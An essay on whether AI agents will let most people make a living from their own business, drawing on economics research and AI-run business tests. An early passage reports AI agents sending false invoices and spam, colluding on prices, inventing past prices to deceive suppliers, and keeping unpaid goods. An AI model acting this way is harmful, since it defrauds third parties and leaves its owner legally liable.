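AI has taken over almost none of the legal responsibility. It has no money to lose, and nobody can fine it or send it to prison, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Using agents may even increase the owner's responsibility.

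In the Bottleneck Labs test, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but a real owner could have faced accusations of fraud. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails in total. At a minute per email, a person would have needed about 47 hours of the 72-hour test to read each one before it was sent.

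Agents have also broken the rules in less obvious ways. Anthropic reports that Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written.

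Competition can also lead agents into illegal behaviour. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran rival machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. In the United States, people who fix prices with competitors can go to prison. Three newer models didn't collude in September, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

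An owner may therefore have to choose between checking the agents' work, which takes up much of the time they save, and accepting risks she doesn't know about. More cautious agents can make it hard to run a business online. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which is understandable because it has no authority to sign contracts.

### Why the remaining work might pay more

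Many economists are hopeful because some of the owner's work is hard to automate. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb set out the argument in *Prediction Machines* (2018), which describes AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and whatever they use with it becomes more valuable. Prediction needs judgment, which they define as working out how good or bad each outcome would be.

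Suppose the caterer gets an AI forecast of a 30% chance of rain at an outdoor wedding. Hiring a tent for $2,000 is worthwhile if a soaked reception would do more than about $6,700 of harm, counting the couple's disappointment and the damage to her reputation. The caterer still has to judge how much harm the rain would do, and that judgment is useful more often as she gets more good forecasts.

The O-ring model supports a similar argument for any task that AI can't yet do. Michael Kremer introduced it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest, so one badly done task can ruin good work on the others. Gans and Goldfarb apply the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) and find that automating some tasks can raise a worker's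 income, because the remaining tasks matter more and she has more time to do them well.

In an invented example, a business would earn $200,000 a year if its owner did all six parts of the work perfectly, but she does each at 80% of the best possible quality. AI then takes over every part except selling and does each at 98%.

| | Quality of the other five tasks | Quality of selling | Earnings | Value of 10 more points of selling quality |
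|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% each | 80% | $52,000 | $7,000 |
| AI does all but the selling | 98% each | 80% | $145,000 | $18,000 |
| AI sells too | 98% each | 90% | $163,000 | – |

Her skill at selling is worth nearly three times as much in the second row as in the first, even though she hasn't improved. This describes Claire Vo well, whose reputation and contacts became more useful once she could write an app with ChatGPT. It also helps explain the 15 businesses that lost money, whose websites and payments worked but were worth almost nothing without customers.

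In the third row, however, AI sells better than she does, and she loses $18,000 a year if she keeps doing the selling herself. The O-ring model therefore supports premise 5 only while the owner does at least one important task better than AI. Her income may rise for years as AI improves, then fall when it takes over the last task, so rising incomes wouldn't show that owners were safe.

Agrawal and colleagues accept that AI could learn to predict human judgment too, given enough examples. An AI trained on reviews from ten thousand rainy weddings might predict better than the caterer how much a soaked reception would hurt her business. Human judgment should remain necessary longest where examples are rare, as in a new kind of business, or where all that matters is what one particular person wants.

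Other versions of the argument rely on trust. Bill Aulet, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in Baskin's *4 ways to navigate entrepreneurship in the age of AI* that products have become so cheap to make that the lasting advantage belongs to "whoever owns the customer". The tests of AI-run businesses support him so far. He also cites chess to argue that the strongest competitor is a human with a computer. That was true for some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

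The evidence from freelancers is mixed. If clients paid more for judgment and trust as other work became cheap, top-rated freelancers should have done better than the rest. On Upwork they didn't, but a rating from strangers is a weak form of trust, and many of the jobs were too simple to need much judgment. Experienced machine-learning programmers did gain.

Even if judgment becomes more valuable, that may not create many owners. In the Kenyan trial, business owners differed widely in how well they chose among the AI's suggestions. When agents do everything else, a person with excellent judgment can apply it to ten businesses as easily as to one. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect some owners to do very well than to believe claim (c), which requires most people to have judgment that others will pay for.

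### An agent anyone can rent

Suppose AI improves until anyone can rent an agent for $500 a month that runs a business as well as the best human owner. The agent finds the opportunity, makes or orders the product, wins the customers and decides what to do next. What would the human owner be paid for?

She wouldn't be paid for the work. Imagine that the agent opens an online shop that makes $60,000 a year before its own rental. The owner keeps $54,000 for doing nothing, so other people rent the same agent and open similar shops. Each new shop takes some customers or forces prices down. People stop entering the market when a shop earns just enough to cover the $6,000 rental and a normal return on the money tied up in it. If that is $20,000 of stock and savings accounts pay 5%, the owner ends up with about $1,000 a year. Some of her customers may also rent the agent and stop buying from anyone.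 (How much the company that rents out the agent could charge is a separate question.)

The entrepreneur could still be paid for something she owns that the AI agent can't copy, such as a shop on a busy corner. But that income is rent, which she would also receive if she leased the shop to someone else. Most people don't own a shop like that.

A person might also contribute local knowledge. The agent may not know that parents at a particular school need childcare until six, and a person who tells it can be first to offer the service. But once rivals see the service, their agents can copy it within days. She would need to keep finding such needs to make a living.

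Some customers will want to deal with a person, whatever an AI agent can do. They may prefer a human therapist or musician, or a caterer who comes to the table to ask how the food was. This preference could support many livelihoods, but they might not be businesses, because the customer is paying for the worker's presence, which the worker could provide as an employee.

The law may also require a human to sign for the agent's work, as it requires doctors to prescribe medicines today. Signing would pay well if few people held the licence or if it required real checking. But if the agent is as good as the best owner, checking its work achieves little, and the customer wants a signature in order to have somebody to sue. An insurance company is more likely to be able to pay damages than a person with modest savings. Medvi bought doctors' services from another company instead of employing doctors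 itself.

Finally, she could decide what the business is for. She might want it to sell only books she likes, or to hire her neighbours. The agent can't make this choice for her, because the right answer depends only on what she wants. But running the business this way is a way of spending money, unless customers happen to share her taste.

So in this world most people could be business owners in the legal sense, but few would make a living from it. Claim (c) would fail because owning a business would be as easy as holding a savings account and would bring in about as much money.

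No such agent exists yet, as the 15 businesses show. But an agent would start to affect owners long before it matched the best of them. One that matched the typical owner would let anyone with $500 a month compete with the weaker half of owners, who would have to accept lower profits or leave the market. The best owners would still earn more than the rest, and might earn more than they do now by running several businesses at once. How soon this could happen depends mostly on how quickly agents improve at selling and judgment, and only their judgment has improved rapidly in tests.

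## Who keeps the profit when everyone has the same tools

In the last example, competition leaves an owner who rents an agent for $6,000 a year with about $1,000. Suppose instead that only one company offers such an agent and charges $50,000 a year. People then stop opening shops once each shop earns about $51,000 before the rental. With fewer shops, customers pay higher prices, but the owner still keeps about $1,000. The rental price determines whether the gains go to customers or to the company that makes the agent.

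Economists use "concentration" for the share of a market's sales that goes to its largest firms. The argument that AI will increase it has four steps:

1. AI makes it cheap to start a business, so more rivals enter.
2. The rivals offer much the same thing and cut their prices.
3. Some of what a business needs stays scarce, such as customers' attention, a trusted brand, data, computing power and the AI models themselves.
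4. Profit goes to whoever owns these things, usually a large firm.

If this is right, premise 5 fails for most new owners even if AI never learns to do their work. When starting a business is cheap, competition can remove the savings from AI, as in the example of the designer whose rivals cut prices by a quarter. It is less clear that large firms would benefit.

### How competition can help large firms

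The best evidence on large firms predates generative AI. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses a five-yearly US business census to follow six sectors that provide about 80% of employment. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose in every sector. In retail it rose by about 14 percentage points. Firms with more than 5,000 employees also increased their share of US employment, from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016.

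Autor and colleagues think tougher competition is the more likely cause of rising concentration, which people often take as a sign that competition has weakened. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, one for $40 and the other for $42. Each might make half the sales if few people compare prices, but the cheaper shop makes nearly all of them if everyone does. In Autor and colleagues' model, founders pay to enter an industry before they know how productive they will be, and the less productive ones close sooner when customers are more sensitive to price. In support, the economists point out that the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth. Concentration rose in Europe too, where regulators have been stricter with large firms.

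On this view, AI could make markets more competitive and still be bad for the average new owner, without any large firm behaving unfairly.

Large firms may also have had better software. James Bessen's *Information Technology and Industry Concentration* (2017) linked rising concentration to systems that firms develop for their own use. Autor and colleagues cite him on Walmart, whose technology for monitoring suppliers and managing stock was arguably beyond the reach of smaller competitors. A corner shop can, however, rent the same generative AI model as Walmart. It still lacks Walmart's sales records, which AI may make more valuable.

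The evidence for rising concentration is weaker in the kinds of business that AI makes easiest to start. In services, the four largest firms had about 14% of an industry's sales on average, and their share rose by less than five points in thirty years. Leading firms also became more specialised. The largest firm in a typical industry was active in 13 other industries in 1982 but fewer than nine in 2012, which may have left more niches open. Competition from thousands of other consultants with the same software is probably a bigger threat to a solo consultant than competition from a very large firm.

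Many people are already trying to start such rivals. 凤凰网科技 reports that applications to start businesses in the US information industry rose by nearly 45% in a year. A San Francisco programme that invests in solo technology founders received 4,500 applications for 10 places, almost five times as many as when it opened.

### What it costs to reach customers

New online sellers usually find customers through a marketplace or by advertising. On Amazon, a seller typically pays a referral fee of about 15% of the price, storage and delivery charges if Amazon handles her goods, and the cost of any ads she buys to appear near the top of search results. In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that many sellers pay the company close to half of their revenue. That isn't all profit for Amazon, because some of it covers warehousing and delivery that sellers would otherwise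 buy elsewhere. Still, a seller who pays that share on $100,000 of sales has about $50,000 left before paying for her goods.

Advertising can absorb almost all the savings from AI, because companies such as Google and Meta sell much of their advertising space by auction. In an invented example, several shops sell similar framed prints, and each makes $30 from a new customer before advertising. They bid against one another until it costs $27 to win a customer, which leaves $3. AI then saves every shop $10 per customer. Each can now afford to bid up to $40, so the cost of winning a customer may rise to $37. The shops would still make $3 per customer, and the company that sells the advertisements would gain the $10 that AI saved.

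A shop whose customers come back can outbid other shops for new customers, because each one is worth more to it. That may be one reason why repeat business separated the top solo founders from the middle in Stripe's data. A bookkeeper who gets her clients through recommendations doesn't have to bid for them, but she can't easily use AI to speed up the recommendations.

### Which firms use AI

Large firms use AI more than small ones, although AI itself gives them no advantage if everyone has the same tools. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six Census Bureau surveys, the latest covering early October 2026. In these surveys, businesses report whether they used AI for anything in the previous two weeks.

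| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees, but far less likely than the largest. The gap between small and large firms shows little sign of closing. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 at firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly at smaller ones. Since then, it has risen at both small and large firms.

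These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of large firms, because a company with 1,000 employees counts as a user even if only one department uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the same survey, finds that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. A two-person firm that uses AI may well use it for a larger share of its work. The survey also leaves out businesses without employees, so it can't show how many solo owners use AI.

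Other surveys suggest new firms are quicker to adopt AI than old ones. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* finds that recently founded small businesses were more likely to pay for AI from the start than those founded earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, finds higher use at younger firms, but also at more productive ones. Adopting AI early may not have mattered much so far, because nine in ten of these executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

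### Dependence on the companies that make the models

Many new firms sell products that run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Bena and colleagues found that, among start-ups whose product depends on generative AI, 43.8% relied heavily on outside models, 51.0% combined them with substantial work of their own, and 5.2% relied on them little. Only 1.3% built the underlying models, infrastructure or data.

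Suppose a start-up charges dentists $50 a month for scheduling software and pays $15 of that for the AI model it runs on. If the price of the model triples, the start-up has $5 left for everything else. The company that makes the model could also add scheduling to its own chatbot and sell it to the same dentists.

Most new businesses are less vulnerable than this. The 43.8% applies only to start-ups that sell AI products, which made up about 43% of the recent start-ups that Bena and colleagues could classify. If the same rate holds for recent AI sellers, slightly under a fifth of all the recent start-ups they classified depend heavily on outside models for what they sell. A caterer who uses ChatGPT to write her menus sells food, and could write the menus herself if ChatGPT became too expensive.

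Only a few companies supply these tools, though. Bena and colleagues found that OpenAI's products made up 49% of mentions of the AI tools start-ups used internally, and Anthropic's made up 22%. New competitors would find it very hard to catch up, because frontier computing power is so expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

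### Why suppliers may not keep the profit

Although AI has only a handful of suppliers, falling prices suggest that they compete fiercely. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of AI in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year, but even a fivefold fall would cut a $15 bill to $3.

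Customers can switch AI suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the four top-rated companies in March 2026 were only 22 points apart on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of votes. A founder who finds her supplier too expensive can move to a rival with little loss of quality, unless she has built her product around one model's quirks.

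She can also use an open-weight model, which its maker publishes for anyone to run on their own or rented computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. This limits what a supplier can charge for last year's abilities, since customers can leave, as Ben Broca did when Claude cost Polsia too much.

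Open-weight models are only a partial answer. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025 after briefly closing. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. For a small business, though, a cheap closed model is about as useful as a cheap open one.

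A founder's AI bill may not fall as fast as these prices. If her rivals use the newest model and give it longer tasks, she may have to do the same, and a model with last year's abilities won't help her much, even if it is very cheap.

Falling prices are good evidence that the model makers won't keep all the profit from AI, but much weaker evidence that small owners will, because lower prices also make it cheaper to copy a business. If Troy Johnston's AI costs fall to a thirteenth of what they were, so do those of anyone who wants to build another app for credit-card benefits, and most of the gain would then go to people with credit cards.

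### Whether small firms are gaining ground

Cai and colleagues are more optimistic, calling generative AI a "pro-competitive force" because the rise in new Chinese firms after ChatGPT's release came entirely from small ones. The new firms had fewer shareholders, and a smaller share of their founders had started another firm in the previous three years. AI therefore seems to have helped people without much money or experience, as its supporters hoped.

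The American evidence is similar. Bena and colleagues found that the extra firms in exposed industries were mostly smaller than the typical entrant, while the number of larger entrants didn't change. New firms also spread beyond the main venture-capital states, and their concentration in particular counties fell by over 16% more in exposed industries than elsewhere.

But both studies count new firms, and neither measures how the market shares of existing ones changed. A hundred new online shops may take very few sales from a large retailer. The fall in new large firms in China could even help established companies, because one well-funded competitor is usually more dangerous to them than several with little money. These results show that AI has made it easier to enter a market, but not that the leading firms are losing share.

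### When an agent does the shopping

AI shopping agents could change how much a brand or an advertisement is worth. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistants, which recommend products, from agents, which choose one for the customer to approve. Amazon and OpenAI already have assistants, and Meta's Muse can already make purchases. In the 2025 holiday season, generative AI tools sent nearly eight times as many visits to US retail websites as a year earlier, though from a modest base.

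Shoppers look at a few products near the top of the page, while an AI agent can search far more widely. Amazon's Shop Direct now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants outside Amazon's marketplace, and Amazon's AI can buy tens of millions of them for customers. In Guo and colleagues' model, a platform displays two products and customers can't easily find a third. Once AI can find the third product, its seller goes from no sales to making a profit.

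In this model, the new competition doesn't always lower prices. Suppose an assistant shows a medium-quality coffee machine both to bargain hunters and to people who care about quality. The seller has to charge everyone the same price, so a discount for the bargain hunters would also reduce what she earns from the others. She may prefer to keep her price high and sell to fewer people. This is encouraging for a small seller with a good product, because an assistant's recommendation may bring in customers without a price war.

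Experiments with real models are less encouraging for newcomers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop in a mock online store with eight products in each category. The models avoided products with a "sponsored" label, which would help sellers who can't afford to advertise. But they also preferred products with higher ratings, more reviews and an "Overall Pick" label from the store. A new business typically has few reviews and no endorsement, so AI shopping agents could make its first customer harder to win.

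The models' purchases were sometimes highly concentrated. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, whereas random choice would have given each fitness watch 12.5% of sales. Some stapler brands never sold. This may be partly because the experiment gave the models no information about the person they were shopping for. An agent told that one customer wants a cheap watch and another wants a stylish one should spread its purchases more widely. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

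When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. A small shop could lose much of its income after such an update without having changed anything, and might never find out why.

Sellers can adapt to the agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping models, which raised a product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. But only one of the eight sellers did this at a time, and they couldn't all have gained market share if they had all done it.

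The effect on advertising depends on who decides what the agent sees. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a platform that can factor in sellers' bids when it ranks their products, and a shopping agent that then chooses among six of them. If position influences the agent, sellers have a reason to pay for a better place even when the agent tends to avoid advertisements. Customers would see one recommendation and might not know that sellers' payments had affected it.

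A platform with its own agent also has a reason to favour sellers who pay it commission. In Guo and colleagues' model, AI can reduce a platform's profit because some customers buy from outside sellers. A real platform could respond by charging those sellers or blocking other companies' agents. Small shops would be safest if customers used many competing agents that could all reach any website. If most people used one agent, its owner would have more control over what they bought than a search engine has now, because search users can scroll past the first result.

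### More firms and more concentration

The largest firms can gain market share even as the number of small firms grows. Suppose 1,000 firms share a market worth $100 million a year, and the four largest have 30% of the sales. AI makes it easier to enter, and the number of firms doubles. Lower prices attract new customers, and the market grows by 10%, but the four largest firms use their brands and data to raise their share to 40%. AI also cuts the other firms' costs from 40% of their sales to 10%.

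| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total sales | $100 million | $110 million |
| Share of the four largest | 30% | 40% |
| Average sales of the other firms | $70,000 | $33,000 |
| Average profit of the other firms | $42,000 | $30,000 |

AI increases both the number of small firms and the market share of large ones, so each group gains by one measure. The small firms' total profit rises from $42 million to about $59 million, but twice as many owners share it, so each earns 29% less on average.

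Claim (a), that more people start businesses, is true in this market. Claim (b), that more people make their main living from one, depends on how profit is spread among the small firms. If an owner needs $40,000 to live on, an equal split gives every owner enough before AI and none enough afterwards. If the $59 million were instead split so that as many owners as possible got exactly $40,000 and the rest got nothing, nearly 1,500 would make a living, about 50% more than before. If most of it went to a few very successful founders, far fewer would.

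## Whether people choose self-employment or are pushed into it

People can make a living from a business and still be worse off than they were in a job. Suppose two designers start working for themselves this year. One turned down a raise because clients were offering her more. The other lost her job, couldn't find another, and now earns $30,000 less than she did. If both live on what they earn, both count towards claim (b), that more people make their main living from a business.

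Economists call the first case pull, because the business looked better than her job, and the second push, because she started a business because she couldn't find a good job. Pull raises the profit she can expect, and push lowers the threshold that profit has to beat. AI could do both to the same person by writing her invoices and doing some of the work her employer used to give her. In the Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili said workers might be leaving firms voluntarily or because companies no longer saw the point of employing them.

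### Signs of push and pull

| Sign | Suggests pull | Suggests push | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did before | Had a job | Was unemployed | People quit jobs they expect to lose |
| Change in income | Same or higher | Lower | Businesses start slowly, and some owners accept less pay for more independence |
| Number of clients | Many | One or two | A well-paid specialist may want only one |
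| Response to a job offer | Turns it down | Takes it | Researchers rarely get to see a real offer |

In a July 2023 survey, only 8.3% of the 11.9 million Americans who worked mainly as independent contractors said they would prefer a different arrangement, compared with 41.6% of on-call workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 9. Preference for arrangement by contingent status and alternative work arrangement*. This is strong evidence that most American contractors at the time were not contracting against their will. However, the survey predates most of the recent rise in business applications, and people who have worked alone for years may have got used to something they didn't originally choose.

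### Why poor countries have so many business owners

Self-employment is already normal in much of the world. Gollin (2000), in *Nobody's Business but My Own*, compared manufacturing workers in more than 50 countries around 1990. Employers and people working on their own account made up less than 2% of these workers in the United States, but almost 80% in Bangladesh and Nigeria. Poschke (2024), in *Wage employment, unemployment and self-employment across countries*, found a similar pattern in cities. In countries with an income per head below $5,000, 45% of the urban labour force is self-employed and 43% has a wage job.

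Claim (c), that most people live from their own business, is already close to true in some very poor places. Few of these owners employ anyone. *Self-Employment in the Developing World*, which covers 74 countries, finds that employers are the best off, followed by wage workers and then by people who work alone outside farming.

Gollin explains the pattern with a version of Lucas's theory in which people can also work for themselves without managing anyone. When a country becomes more productive, wages rise relative to the cost of machinery. The most able managers then run larger, better-equipped firms, and owners with modest business talent earn more by working for them. He estimates that productivity alone could account for as much as two-thirds of the variation between countries. On this account, a street trader in a poor country may be making the best choice available, and banning street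 trading would make her poorer.

Poschke emphasises how hard it is to find and keep a job. He calculates unemployed people as a share of everyone who is either unemployed or in wage work. Where this share is one percentage point higher, self-employment in cities is about 1.3 points higher, or 0.7 points higher among countries with similar incomes. In his model, which he fitted to data from 37 countries, worse job markets raise self-employment about as much as they raise unemployment. They also lower the average productivity of the self-employed, because people settle for weaker business ideas when their chances of finding a job look poor.

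Jaar points to research on a related cause, which is that people without unemployment insurance can't afford a long job search. Americans have such insurance, but in most states it lasts 26 weeks or less. Traders Union's *U.S. workers turn to startups as AI growth, layoffs and office mandates* reports that by March 2026, more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, up from about 18% three years earlier.

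The best test of how many self-employed people would rather have a job comes from an experiment in rural India. For *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) hired about a quarter of the workers in some local labour markets for month-long jobs elsewhere. If everyone left behind had already been doing what they preferred, local employers would have had to raise wages to replace the missing workers. Wages rose in the busy season, but in the slack season other people took the vacant jobs at the old wage, and total employment stayed the same. The researchers conclude that at least 24% of slack-season self-employment among these casual workers exists only because they can't find a job.

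### Whether AI could reverse the pattern

Self-employment fell as countries grew richer because productivity raised what most people could earn in a firm by more than it raised what they could earn alone. AI that raises both equally wouldn't change this. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 in a firm and could make $90,000 on her own. If AI raises both figures by half, the gap grows from $10,000 to $15,000 and she has more reason to stay. To give her a reason to leave, AI would have to raise her solo earnings by considerably more than it raises her salary. Cheaper support work could do this, because it would help her more on her own than in a firm that already provides much of that support.

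The other possibility is that AI makes jobs scarcer or worse paid. Self-employment would then rise for the same reason it is high in poor countries, even if the economy were producing more than ever. Poschke's model suggests that new businesses would also be weaker on average. The median revenue of solo companies on Stripe is falling, which fits this, but it would also fall if AI made it easy for people with good jobs to try out weak ideas.

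### Where recent founders came from

The most detailed evidence that people are pulled into self-employment comes from Bena and colleagues, who examined the careers of start-up founders on LinkedIn. After generative AI spread, founders in industries exposed to it became more likely, relative to other founders, to have left one of the fastest-growing tenth of employers. They didn't become more likely to have left one of the fastest-shrinking tenth, or to take a pay cut when they started their company.

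These founders were also less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education, but they had earned as much in their previous jobs as founders elsewhere. The share who described themselves in terms of AI skills roughly doubled. AI therefore seems to have drawn capable technical staff without a management background into entrepreneurship. In the earlier wave of AI that Yan and Zhou studied, the gains went mainly to more experienced workers.

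A growing company can still dismiss people, and an engineer may leave a good job because she expects it to disappear. A bigger limitation is that Bena and colleagues took their start-ups from a database of innovative companies and could find founders' profiles for only about a third of them. A bookkeeper who lost her job and now works for two former clients probably wouldn't be in that database. Bena and colleagues also cite a study of the technology sector by Bao, Lou and Sun (2025), which suggests that generative AI may have pushed displaced workers into starting companies. Both findings could be right, because layoffs were unusually common in that sector.

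Gusto asked a broader group of new owners about their motives. According to Terrazas, the wish to be one's own boss used to be the main reason, but in 2025 it came second at 46%. The share who cited building financial stability or a future asset rose from 42% to 51%. This motive is hard to classify as choice or pressure, because someone might cite it after seeing a chance to build wealth or after seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

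Few founders said they started a business because they had lost a job. Even in Generation X, the group most likely to give this reason, only 10% did. But the question doesn't count graduates who never found a job, the people Bussgang has in mind when he describes a generation "forced by economic necessity" into business. The same survey does provide some evidence against his view. Generation Z started only 9% of new businesses in 2025, less than its share of the workforce, and its founders were the most likely to say they were seizing an opportunity.

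In *Is technology fueling self-employment*, Bachmann and Milasi describe a study that followed workers in 31 European countries from 2014 to 2019. People in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to start working for themselves without employees, but also more likely to return to a job. Workers in occupations exposed to automation, which replaces routine tasks, were less likely to become self-employed.

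People who return to employment may have seen their business fail, or may have wanted a job all along. They may also have tried self-employment at little cost and then got a better offer. Bachmann and Milasi think the first two explanations apply mainly to workers with low skills and low wages. The study ended three years before ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to who moves between employment and self-employment than to how many people do so now. It may still help explain why the number of self-employed Americans has barely changed.

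### Layoffs and missing first jobs

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for cutting staff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs, counted nearly 50,000 cuts linked to AI in the first four months of 2026, about 17% of the total, according to News Times' *When firms go low, employees go solo* (2026). In all of 2025 it counted 55,000, or 4.5%.

In a Gallup survey from the first quarter of 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause of their layoff (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). But workers may not know why their employer cut jobs, and employers may prefer to blame AI rather than admit they hired too many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that critics accused the payments company Block of doing this after it cut around half its staff, and that Block denied it.

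Even if the employers are right, these layoffs are too few to explain the rise in business applications. Americans filed roughly two million applications in those four months, so if each of the 50,000 workers had filed one, they would account for about 2.5% of the total. Ordinary layoffs push far more people toward self-employment, since employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026 alone. Malone's *From layoff to launchpad* describes Kathleen Borgueta, who founded a company after losing her job when the US government dismantled its foreign aid agency. AI may have helped her start the company, but it didn't cause her job loss.

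The people who lose their jobs may also be the least able to start a business with AI. In the Gallup survey, 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed people. The difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry. Laid-off workers who rarely use AI may also find it harder to be rehired in technology, where three-quarters of job advertisements in June 2026 required AI skills, according to Fortune's *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch, Gen Z faces* (2026).

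Weak hiring can push people into business even without layoffs. Korn Ferry's *‘I Want to be Founder!’ ‘No, I Do!’* reports that entry-level jobs are down 16% and that much of the growth in new businesses "undoubtedly" comes from people who feel they have no other option. The drop in entry-level jobs doesn't prove that claim, because many new founders are in mid-career. Palagashvili told the Senate that two recent studies had found fewer people aged 22 to 25 entering the occupations most exposed to AI. But young people in less exposed groups were struggling too, so AI may not be the main cause.

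Palagashvili also points out that the payroll records behind some of this research leave out graduates who freelance instead of joining a firm, just as they leave out the unemployed. Some of the missing young employees could therefore be new business owners, though the records can't show how many, or whether they would have preferred a job.

### How people do after losing a job

A business can succeed even if its owner was pushed into starting it. In *Aiming Low*, d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick (2025) used tax records for all Canadians from 2001 to 2021 to find people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. A mass layoff hits good and bad workers alike, so it comes closer than an ordinary dismissal to pushing people out at random. These workers became significantly more likely to start a business.

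d'Astous and colleagues then compared them with people who had started the same kind of business by choice, in the same year and industry. Laid-off workers who started unincorporated businesses did better than the volunteers. Those who set up companies did worse. A simple business needs little money or preparation, and someone who needs the income may work harder at it than someone who mainly wanted to be her own boss. A company takes more resources, which a person who didn't plan to leave her job may lack. Having worked alongside people who owned businesses helped laid-off founders of companies, but having held a senior position didn't.

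This is encouraging for Srinivas's advice to laid-off workers, at least if they start small. But it compares them with other founders, not with the jobs they lost, and their employment and wages fell sharply for years. A laid-off accountant may run a better small practice than someone who chose to start one, and still earn less than she used to. Gupta and colleagues found that workers who left AI-exposed start-ups also spent longer unemployed before taking their lower-paid jobs, so many such workers would evidently rather wait for a job than start a business.

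### Self-employed people with little control

Standard surveys mistake some self-employed people for employees. These people show more signs of having been pushed into self-employment than other business owners do, such as having only one or two clients, working part-time and being short of money. Abraham and colleagues also found that they are more likely to belong to disadvantaged groups, and much more likely than employees to earn too little to live on adequately. Counting them as self-employed would therefore make self-employment look both more common and less attractive.

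Many self-employed people have little of the independence that is supposed to make up for lower pay. *Are the Self-Employed Really their Own Boss?* (Abraham, Houseman and Truesdale, 2026), a second paper based on the same survey, reports that more than 40% don't have a lot of say over how they do their work, and 40% don't have strong control over their schedules. Most of those with little control over their schedules also have unpredictable or volatile hours. For example, a cleaner whose only client texts her each morning to say whether to come in has the insecurity of running a business but can't choose her own hours.

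Self-employed work is better on average than these cases suggest. Traders Union reports that, in the same survey, 46% of self-employed workers had what the researchers define as a quality job, compared with 39% of employees. Self-employment includes both the cleaner and the consultant who turns clients away, so we can learn little about either from a rise in the total.

### What an American employee gives up

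Large American employers usually pay most of the cost of their employees' health insurance. Someone who leaves to work for herself has to buy her own, unless she can join a spouse's plan. She generally can't claim unemployment insurance if her clients disappear. The federal minimum wage and overtime rules don't apply to her, so she can earn less than the minimum wage in a bad week. She also takes over her employer's half of the taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare, which is 7.65% of pay for most workers.

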